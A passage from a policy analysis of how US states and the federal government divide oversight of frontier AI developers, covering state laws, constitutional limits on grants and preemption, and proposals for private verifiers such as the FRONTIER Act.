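3. The developer then satisfies California's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it has broken California law.
4. The office must revoke its regulation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

OSHA decides whether a state's workplace safety rules are at least as effective as the federal ones, whereas here the state judges the federal rules. The provision could give some force to CAISI's voluntary guidance, because California could penalize a large developer that chose to follow the guidance instead of the state's rules and then failed to do so. But this substitution applies only to incident reporting, and a developer would still have to publish and follow a safety framework.

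New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. Illinois goes further and accepts a federal standard in place of its whole law if the standard also requires equivalent audits. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but would probably be too long for the other two states. To collect one set of comparable reports, a federal monitor would therefore have to meet the strictest state's terms, unless Congress displaced the state laws, as some current bills would.

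### The case for the states

States acted when Congress did not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026), but Congress did not pass its own frontier safety law. The Trump administration opposed the states' efforts. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

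Illinois legislators passed their bill almost unanimously. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026). After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software flaws, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. Its June 2026 executive order made the review voluntary.

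It is less clear that the states chose well. CSIS calls the states test beds and finds that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. This helps show which bills can pass, but not which rules make models safer. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, studies the three laws and defends the modest approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of the laws' content, but it would support a federal transparency law just as well.

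States can also revise their laws quickly. In January 2026, a few weeks after the governor signed the RAISE Act, a New York senator introduced a bill to replace its whole text. The replacement became law on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. By contrast, Congress has updated the base year for TANF's caseload credit only twice since 1996.

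However, New York's revision removed one of the act's strongest requirements. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group also complains that SB 53 "lacks updateability". California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 2027, 15 months after the governor signed the law. If METR's time horizons doubled every 3.6 months over that period, they would grow more than tenfold.

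Another argument for state authority is that a second enforcer protects the public if companies capture the first, so that it serves the industry it oversees. For example, if a federal and a state enforcer would each ignore a serious violation 30 per cent of the time, both would ignore it only 9 per cent of the time, provided their failures are independent. Supporters have in mind cases like California's suit against OpenAI, which the state brought while the federal government was resisting regulation.

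But the failures may not be independent, because the same companies lobby both governments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, even though it requires audits. Their support could mean that the bill is sensible, that it costs them little, or both.

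The risk of regulatory capture is also a stronger reason for states to enforce rules than for states to choose them. A state attorney general could be a second enforcer of a federal rule, as SB 53 already allows for incident reports.

### The case against them

Because developers release the same model everywhere, one state's rules can become the whole country's. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer told Congress that the idea of states as laboratories "does not work" when one or two large states impose their standard on the nation. Illinois's audits, for example, cannot easily be limited to a developer's business in Illinois. People in other states will share any benefit and some of the cost, although they did not vote for the legislators who made the choice.

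This also makes the audits a poor experiment, because researchers will have no unaudited developers for comparison. They could still learn what an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and how much developers redact. This information is useful, but audits in one state would be enough to provide it, so it is not a strong reason to give all 50 states the same freedom.

Most states would also have little to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a grant divided among 50 states would mostly go to states with no leading developer's head office to inspect. The states would have to compete for the same few specialists, whom the companies can pay far more. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* treated the industry's concentration in California as an opportunity for regulation. If that is right, it supports trusting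 California with the job rather than spreading it among the states.

Federal agencies have much of the expertise. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the most serious judgements, such as whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, may depend on classified information. Federal agencies can share it with state officials who have clearance, but states cannot make them do so. The state laws allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government but can't oblige it to send anything back. They also let developers redact published documents to protect national security, which may remove the parts that a state inspector most needs.

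The federal government also has powers that states lack. In June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Even so, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, while a state can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident. Neither the federal government nor the states have both the knowledge and the legal power that good oversight would need.

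### Who pays for a rule and who benefits

Sigman's work on rivers suggests that states do less about harm to people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a state that hosts an AI developer may do less about harm the developer causes to people outside the state.

Suppose a safety rule would cost the host state 10 units in lost jobs and taxes, and would avert 100 units of expected harm across the country. If the host state would suffer 8 per cent of that harm, the rule is worth only 8 units to it. The state would therefore reject the rule, though the country as a whole would have gained 90 units.

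A rule that averts national harm *H* at a cost *C* to the host state benefits the country whenever *H* is greater than *C*. If the state bears a share *s* of the harm, it gains only when *sH* is greater than *C*. With a share of 8 per cent, the rule has to avert more than 12.5 times as much harm as it costs before the state has a reason to adopt it.

California legislated anyway, so the example must leave something out. It may set the state's share of the harm too low. California has about 12 per cent of the country's people, and if it also bore 12 per cent of the harm, the rule would be worth 12 and would narrowly pass. Developers may also gain little by moving, because New York's law applies to any covered model operating in the state, wherever the company is based. California therefore has less reason to fear that its developers will leave.

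State politicians may also value something the calculation omits, which is credit for national leadership. A governor can win that credit even if most of the benefit goes to people in other states. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as a way to establish the state as a world leader in trustworthy AI. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

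The most convincing explanation, though, is that SB 53 costs California little. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Suppose a host state bears 8 per cent of the national harm, and a light rule would cost it 1 and avert national harm of 20. The state gains 1.6 from the reduced harm, so it adopts the rule. It still rejects a stronger rule that would cost it 10 and avert harm of 100, because its share of that benefit is only 8. The country therefore gains a net 19 instead of 90.

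California's record fits this pattern. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from industry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom gave other reasons for the veto, chiefly that SB 1047 covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. The record therefore doesn't prove that industry opposition led to the veto, but it suggests that spillovers are more likely to leave a host state with weak rules than with none.

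Incentives differ for a state that hosts no leading developer, because most of the cost falls elsewhere. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the country's people. If it bore 4 per cent of the harm and only 1 of the 10 in costs, the strong rule would be worth 4 to it and would pass easily. This may help explain why Illinois kept mandatory audits when California dropped them. New York fits this explanation less well, since it also dropped them even though none of the three companies has its headquarters there.

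A state without AI developers could adopt a rule that is bad for the country. Suppose a rule costs the country 50 and averts harm of 30, and Illinois bears 2 per cent of the cost and would have suffered 4 per cent of the harm. Illinois bears a cost of 1 and avoids harm of 1.2, so it gains 0.2 while the country loses 20. Letting every state choose can therefore produce rules that are too weak in states with developers and too strict in states without them.

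States can reduce the problem by acting together. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). If they also bore 40 per cent of the harm, the strong rule would be worth 40 to them jointly, against a cost of 10. Their share of the population, about 21 per cent, is probably a better guide to their share of the harm, but the rule would still be worth about 21 to them, more than it costs.

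Federal money could also help. In the original example the host state falls short by 2, so a federal payment of slightly more than 2 would persuade it to adopt a rule worth 90 to the country. The payment would have to depend on the state adopting the rule, because a block grant that it received either way would still leave it comparing 8 with 10.

### Building models and using them

The arguments against state authority are mostly about rules on how companies build models, and they are much weaker for rules on how people and businesses use those models. If a state restricts what a landlord may do with an AI screening tool, most of the tenants who benefit live in that state. In the earlier example, a state that bore 95 per cent of the harm would compare 95 with 10 and adopt the rule.

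Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders, partly because the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if states left developers alone. But the spillover argument supports a similar division regardless of the firm's interests.

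States have been actively regulating uses of AI, with support from both parties. In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, or on similar products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A similar mix of states passed laws on AI in mental health care and professional licensing. States already license therapists and doctors, so they have relevant staff and experience for regulating these uses, but not for testing frontier models.

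Unlike rules on building models, these laws could also let researchers compare states. A federal auditor could collect the same data from each state and publish the results, much as NAEP does for schools.

Building AI and using it are sometimes hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws regulate both, and that a law on chatbots may require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. A developer's internal use of its own model is also a difficult case. That use may take place entirely in one California office, but a model that escaped control there could cause harm anywhere.

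States are better placed to choose a safety rule when a company can comply in one state without changing the model for everyone else. For example, a company can show a warning to users in Utah, check their ages or switch off a feature there, which leaves other states free to choose differently. But retraining a frontier model for Utah alone would be impractical, so if Utah adopted a rule that required retraining, it would in effect be choosing for every state.

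## What can the federal government lawfully ask of states, and what can grant money secure?

### Congress may not give states orders

Congress cannot order states to oversee AI developers. The Constitution lets it regulate people and companies but not command state legislatures, a limit called the anti-commandeering rule.

The modern rule comes from *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste. In 1985 Congress passed a law to make states arrange for the disposal of low-level waste produced within their borders. States that met the deadlines received money. States with disposal sites could charge more for waste from states that missed the deadlines, and eventually refuse it. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste or pay for any resulting damage. The Supreme Court upheld the payments and the disposal charges but struck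 down the last provision, because it made states choose between two options and Congress had no power to order either. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also worried that voters who dislike a federal order may blame the state officials who had to carry it out.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) applied the rule to state and local officials, striking down a federal gun law's requirement that local police chiefs check handgun buyers until a national system was ready. So Congress could not assign California's Office of Emergency Services to inspect OpenAI. The Court left open whether Congress may require states to hand over information, which is what a federal auditor would most want. A cautious drafter would therefore make reporting a condition of a grant.

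In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot require one to. The case concerned a federal statute that stopped most states from legalising sports betting. Congress can still displace state law by regulating private parties or giving them rights. For example, the federal airline deregulation law bars states from making laws about fares and routes. The Court regards it as valid because it gives airlines a right to set their own.

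### Congress may pay them

Congress can offer states money to do things it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it voted to withhold 5 per cent, and later 10 per cent, of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Supreme Court said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and must not coerce states or induce them to do something unconstitutional.

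South Dakota stood to lose about $4 million in the first year, less than 0.5 per cent of its budget. The Court called this "relatively mild encouragement", but it was enough to get every state to a drinking age of 21 by the middle of 1988.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 put far more money at risk. It expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money. For the average state, that was more than 10 per cent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found this coercive, and the Court ruled that the federal government could withhold only the expansion money. Ten states had still not accepted the expansion in 2025, although the federal government would have paid 90 per cent of the cost.

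The Supreme Court has never said where coercion begins between half of 1 per cent and 10 per cent of a state's budget. An AI grant would be too small for this to matter, but unclear conditions could be a problem. In 2021 Congress gave states $195 billion in pandemic aid and barred them from using it to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the government could not enforce this condition against the 13 states in the case because they could not tell what it prohibited. A grant that required "adequate oversight of frontier AI" would invite the same challenge, but one that required a state to send CAISI every incident report within five days would not.

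### Congress may offer to let states regulate

Conditional preemption, the arrangement behind workplace safety and clean air plans, does not depend on money. The leading case, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), concerned a 1977 law that set standards for surface coal mining and let any state enforce them through its own approved programme. A federal office would regulate the mines in states that chose not to. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously because no state had to take part or spend anything. Tennessee gave up its programme in 1984, and the federal office took over.

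In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Court narrowly allowed Congress to require state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards, though not to adopt them. The Court reasoned that Congress could have taken over much of electricity regulation, so it could set this condition on states that chose to keep regulating. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably let states keep regulating AI developers on condition that they hold hearings on a CAISI standard.

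In both cases Congress had the power to regulate the industry itself. It almost certainly has that power over frontier developers, which sell nationwide. But because CAISI's standards are voluntary, a state that declined the offer today would leave its developers with no binding federal safety rules.

### What states may do while Congress does nothing

Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that "while federal law can preempt state law, the absence of federal law cannot." But even without a federal statute, courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. They infer this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over interstate trade. State laws usually may not favour local businesses over outsiders. Under the *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) test, a law that treats both alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade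 is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The Court still rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The justices disagreed about how to apply the *Pike* test, but a majority left it available for future cases.

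California's SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law, since the companies that bear most of its cost have their headquarters in California. New York's and Illinois's laws are more like the pork law, because they apply to developers based elsewhere. But they treat local and outside companies alike, and a court would have to weigh the cost of writing reports and hiring auditors against the benefit of preventing mass deaths.

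In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase from dormant Commerce Clause law. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that the White House used the phrase differently. Judges applying *Pike* weigh a state law's burdens on interstate trade against its local benefits, whereas the White House proposal concerns burdens on AI and includes no comparable weighing. Congress could adopt the White House's standard, but courts cannot apply it until then.

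### The moratorium of 2025

Congress came close to using a grant against state AI laws in 2025. The House version of that year's budget bill had no grant attached and would have directly banned states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years (quoted in Hung (2026), *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

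Hung argues that the ban strained the limits of preemption, because it would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. For private developers, that objection is weaker than it first appears, because the airline law also displaced state rules without putting equivalent federal ones in their place. The ban was more vulnerable where it applied to state government itself. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, gives the example of a legislature that wants to limit how its own judges use AI to draft opinions. A federal law that stopped it would look much more like the order in *Murphy*.

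In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to satisfy the rules for budget bills, which must mainly concern spending and revenue. His version tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.5 billion fund for extending fast internet service. It would have added $500 million to the fund, and states that wanted the new money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Alvarez, who opposed the ban, argued that the wording probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk too.

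The difference matters under the spending rules. The new money averaged $10 million a state, which no court would call coercive. The whole fund averaged $850 million a state, roughly 1.4 per cent of what an average state spends in a year, and states would receive it over several years. Even that is far less than the Medicaid funding states were once threatened with losing. But Congress created the fund in 2021 without any condition about AI, and the Supreme Court has warned against surprising states with new conditions on money they have already accepted.

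The condition was also unclear. It would have blocked laws that restrict AI while allowing those that "facilitate" it, and Alvarez doubted that anyone could apply the distinction consistently. A law requiring safety audits, for example, restricts developers but might also make hospitals more willing to buy their products.

Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored a late compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote is weak evidence that senators want states to regulate AI. Alvarez attributes the defeat mostly to the drafting and the budget procedure, and Cruz promised to try again.

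### The executive order

President Trump tried a similar condition without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would become ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for leftover broadband money meant for uses other than building networks. The order also told other agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such laws or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the money.

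This order used grants to reduce states' choices, which is the opposite of New Federalism's aim. It also has a weaker legal basis than the Senate moratorium, because Congress decides the conditions on federal spending and a president who adds one needs authority from a statute. A federal appeals court ruled against Trump on this point in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The broadband law gives the Commerce Department some discretion, but it does not mention state AI laws.

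The order links AI to broadband on the grounds that conflicting state laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. That connection is weak for a law like SB 53, because the deadline for reporting a stolen model has no obvious effect on whether a rural home gets broadband. But the Supreme Court has not yet struck down a grant condition for being unrelated to the grant, so a state would do better to argue that Trump lacked the authority to impose the condition.

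States could not be sure what they stood to lose because the federal government had not issued the rules. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the fund, said it needed more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce had also missed its deadline for the list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, published in the spring.

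In September NTIA decided to spend part of the remaining $21 billion on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and to decide on other uses once it knew how much that would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites one estimate that this work would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving at least $11 billion for everything else. The three-step process could take up to 277 days.

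States kept passing AI laws in the meantime, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. The threat may have discouraged some bills that never became public, but it did not stop the states that most wanted to regulate developers.

California's response to a different broadband condition suggests what might happen if the AI condition took effect. In November the state accepted $1.4 billion for building networks, although consumer advocates feared that the grant terms would nullify its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The state's utility regulator wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter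 little weight, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). For now, California has both the money and its law, and the dispute may not be settled until the state enforces the law or Washington withholds the money.

### The lawsuits so far

The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they regulate interstate trade. In the first such case, in April 2026, the department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. The government's complaint did not mention effects on other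 states, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

No court decided the question. The parties jointly asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might change the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The legislature then repealed the law. A replacement takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. Colorado had already delayed the original law twice, so the lawsuit was probably only one reason for the repeal.

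In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerns a frontier safety law or tests the funding condition.

### How much a grant would have to be

A state AI safety office would be cheap by the standards of federal grants. Twenty-five specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $7.5 million a year. Another $2.5 million for computing and outside testers would bring the total to $10 million. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the entire federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The testing budget would cover little testing, given how much long benchmark tasks cost.

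Fifty such offices would cost $500 million a year, as much as the Senate moratorium would have added to the broadband fund. They would also need 1,250 specialists, and recruiting them would be harder than funding the offices.

| Offer or threat | Money at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking age, 1984 | Under 0.5% of South Dakota's budget in the first year | Every state complied by 1988 |
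| Medicaid expansion, 2010 | Over 10% of an average state's budget | The Court found the threat coercive |
| AI moratorium, 2025 | $10 million per state on average, or $850 million if it covered the whole fund | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order, 2025 | An unsettled part of $21 billion | States kept passing AI laws |
| A grant for a state AI office | $10 million a year, or 0.003% of California's budget | Hypothetical |

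California's budget for 2025–26 was about $321 billion. To match the share of the state budget that South Dakota stood to lose, an AI grant to California would have to be about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 160 times the cost of the office. California would have to spend most of the money on something else, and the less that had to do with AI safety, the easier it would be to challenge the condition as unrelated.

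Whether a host state accepts a strict rule also depends more on the jobs and taxes it could lose than on the cost of the office. If one developer's employees had $1 billion of taxable income and paid an average of 10 per cent in state income tax, the state would collect $100 million a year from them. A $10 million grant would not persuade it to risk losing that company.

A small grant could still help states that already want to oversee developers. It could pay for staff, security clearances and shared testing equipment, and in return states could agree to use one definition of an incident and send their data to CAISI. Such conditions are clear, closely related to the grant and inexpensive to meet. The money might achieve less in New York and Illinois, which could use it to lower the fees they charge developers instead of hiring staff, unless Congress required them to maintain their own spending.

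### Which states would get the money

Block grants usually divide money by a formula, but no simple formula suits an industry with so few companies. The table shows three ways to divide $100 million. The second column of figures is based only on where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, and the third gives every state $1 million before dividing the rest by headquarters.

| State | By population | By developers' headquarters | $1 million each, then by headquarters |
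|---|---|---|---|
| California | $11.6 million | $100 million | $51 million |
| Texas | $9.2 million | $0 | $1 million |
| New York | $5.8 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Illinois | $3.7 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Wyoming | $0.2 million | $0 | $1 million |

Dividing the money by population would send about $79 million to states other than the three AEI lists as having frontier laws. Wyoming's share would not pay for one specialist at the salary assumed above. Dividing it by the location of company headquarters would put the money where the work is, but senators from 49 states would have little reason to vote for it. Counting more companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would add Washington state and perhaps one or two others.

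The compromise in the last column would be easier to pass, but it would waste about half the money and give California five times what the office described above would cost. Congress would also have to update the formula often, because developers can move or fall behind.

A population formula suits oversight of AI use better than oversight of frontier developers, because every state has hospitals, landlords and schools that use AI, and larger states have more of them. For frontier developers, a grant to a few named states or to a joint office would fit better, but it would no longer be a block grant to the states in general.

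### Taking money from a state that fails

Suppose a state uses its grant to employ 20 inspectors, each of whom finds three serious problems a year. They find 60, but the federal target is 70, so the federal government cuts the grant by a tenth. The state can then employ 18 inspectors, who find 54. After another cut of a tenth, it can employ about 16, who find 48. Each cut makes the state more likely to miss the target again, while developers face less scrutiny and pay no penalty.

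TANF partly remedies this by making a penalised state replace the lost federal money with its own, which protects the service if the state stays in the programme. But a state can leave, and one with little interest in regulating developers could easily give up $10 million. A state might even prefer to fail if lax oversight helped it attract developers.

Federal officials would foresee this and hesitate to impose the penalty. They could pay bonuses for good work instead, but the money would go to the states that needed help least. They could also threaten to withhold other money, as the Clean Air Act does with highway funds. For AI, federal grants for computing centres or university research might be suitable, because they relate to the subject, state officials value them, and a state could lose them without losing any inspectors.

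Smaller penalties could work for narrow duties. If Congress paid a state $500,000 a year for sending incident data in a standard format, federal officials could stop that payment when the data did not arrive, without cutting the money for inspectors' salaries.

If the inspections themselves were poor, the better remedy would be to spend the withheld money on federal inspectors for the same developers. But a grant law alone would not give those inspectors the right to enter a company's offices or see its records, so Congress would also have to give a federal agency power over the developers, as it did with the coal mines in *Hodel*.

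## Could private verifiers or the developers themselves hold the discretion instead?

Many of the problems with state authority come from the states' own interests. Congress could keep the rest of the New Federalism model, with a federal goal and federal monitoring, and let private bodies or the developers choose the means. Unlike a state, a firm that checks OpenAI's safety work would not lose tax revenue if OpenAI moved to another state. The main objection to the idea is that the firm could lose OpenAI as a customer.

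### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments make companies buy regulation from private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a firm would regulate. The government would choose an outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and audit them afterwards. Every company covered would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules for the company, monitor it and penalise violations.

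Hadfield and Clark think officials are too slow at turning broad goals into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies are better at it, but they end up deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for innovation, a choice Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make. Their plan leaves that choice to government and the technical work to specialists. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that constantly samples each bank's transactions, a tool Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector would build.

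Giving discretion to private regulators resembles New Federalism with firms in place of states, but it depends even more on measuring outcomes, because a private regulator doesn't answer to voters. Payment fraud is common enough that a government could count cases and soon tell a good bank regulator from a bad one, but it could not judge regulators of frontier AI this way, because even a careless developer may go years without a catastrophe.

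Without a good measure of results, competition could reward leniency. Suppose a strict regulator would make a developer spend $20 million a year on extra safeguards, and a lenient one would require only $2 million. The developer saves $18 million by choosing the lenient one. If that contract earns the regulator $3 million, and losing its licence would cost it $30 million, the regulator profits on average from leniency unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10 per cent. If the government revoked licences only after a catastrophe, the chance would probably be far lower, so the government would have to inspect the regulators' work itself. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every case.

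### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer could ask a private body, authorised and overseen by government, to certify that it meets a higher standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse its models. If a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster but generally not the developer. The protection would not extend to claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

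Ball proposes that private bodies certify whole companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and a legal threshold based on one model's characteristics soon goes out of date. Several private bodies would compete with each other, and the scheme would also compete with ordinary law, since any developer could choose not to join.

The number of developers that joined would depend on how much the protection was worth to them. A developer that expected misuse lawsuits to cost it $10 million a year would have little reason to accept safeguards costing $15 million, even if they prevented $500 million of harm. If courts became more willing to hold developers liable, more developers would join, but the protection would remove a stronger deterrent. So the public gains only if the private bodies require more of developers than they would have done for fear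 of lawsuits.

The incentive from liability is weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so it has no reason to pay for protection from the other $950 billion.

### How developers' own frameworks have held up

California, New York and Illinois already leave most of the choice to the developers, who write their own safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, is critical of the results. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the top three AI companies have all dropped or sidestepped safety promises within the past two years. There are public examples for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

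Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it tests its models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report and did not publish one until weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without protections the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

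In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing while competitors continued would not make anyone safer. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

The frameworks have also led companies to take burdensome precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and filtering to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions that July with an agent that could use a computer. Some of the retreats may also have been sensible, since nobody writing in 2023 knew much about the models of 2026. But in each case the company itself decided what its promise meant and whether to keep it.

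State law only partly changes this. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let an outsider judge whether developers' promises are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework, as Illinois will require. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO),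 a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes and who will do the work. The government can grant the licence only if it finds that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. It must revoke the licence if the IVO seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

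Verifiers would have far better access than METR and other outside testers get under voluntary agreements. A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted material, records, staff and computer systems. The developer may set reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO must describe any significant limit in its report.

The bill sets out what happens after an assessment:

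1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended fixes.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

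If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

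Except in such an emergency, the IVO can only recommend fixes. A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting its response. But the verification section does not list rejecting a recommended fix as a violation, so a developer that openly declined one would mainly risk bad publicity and closer federal attention.

### What counts as acceptable

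The IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

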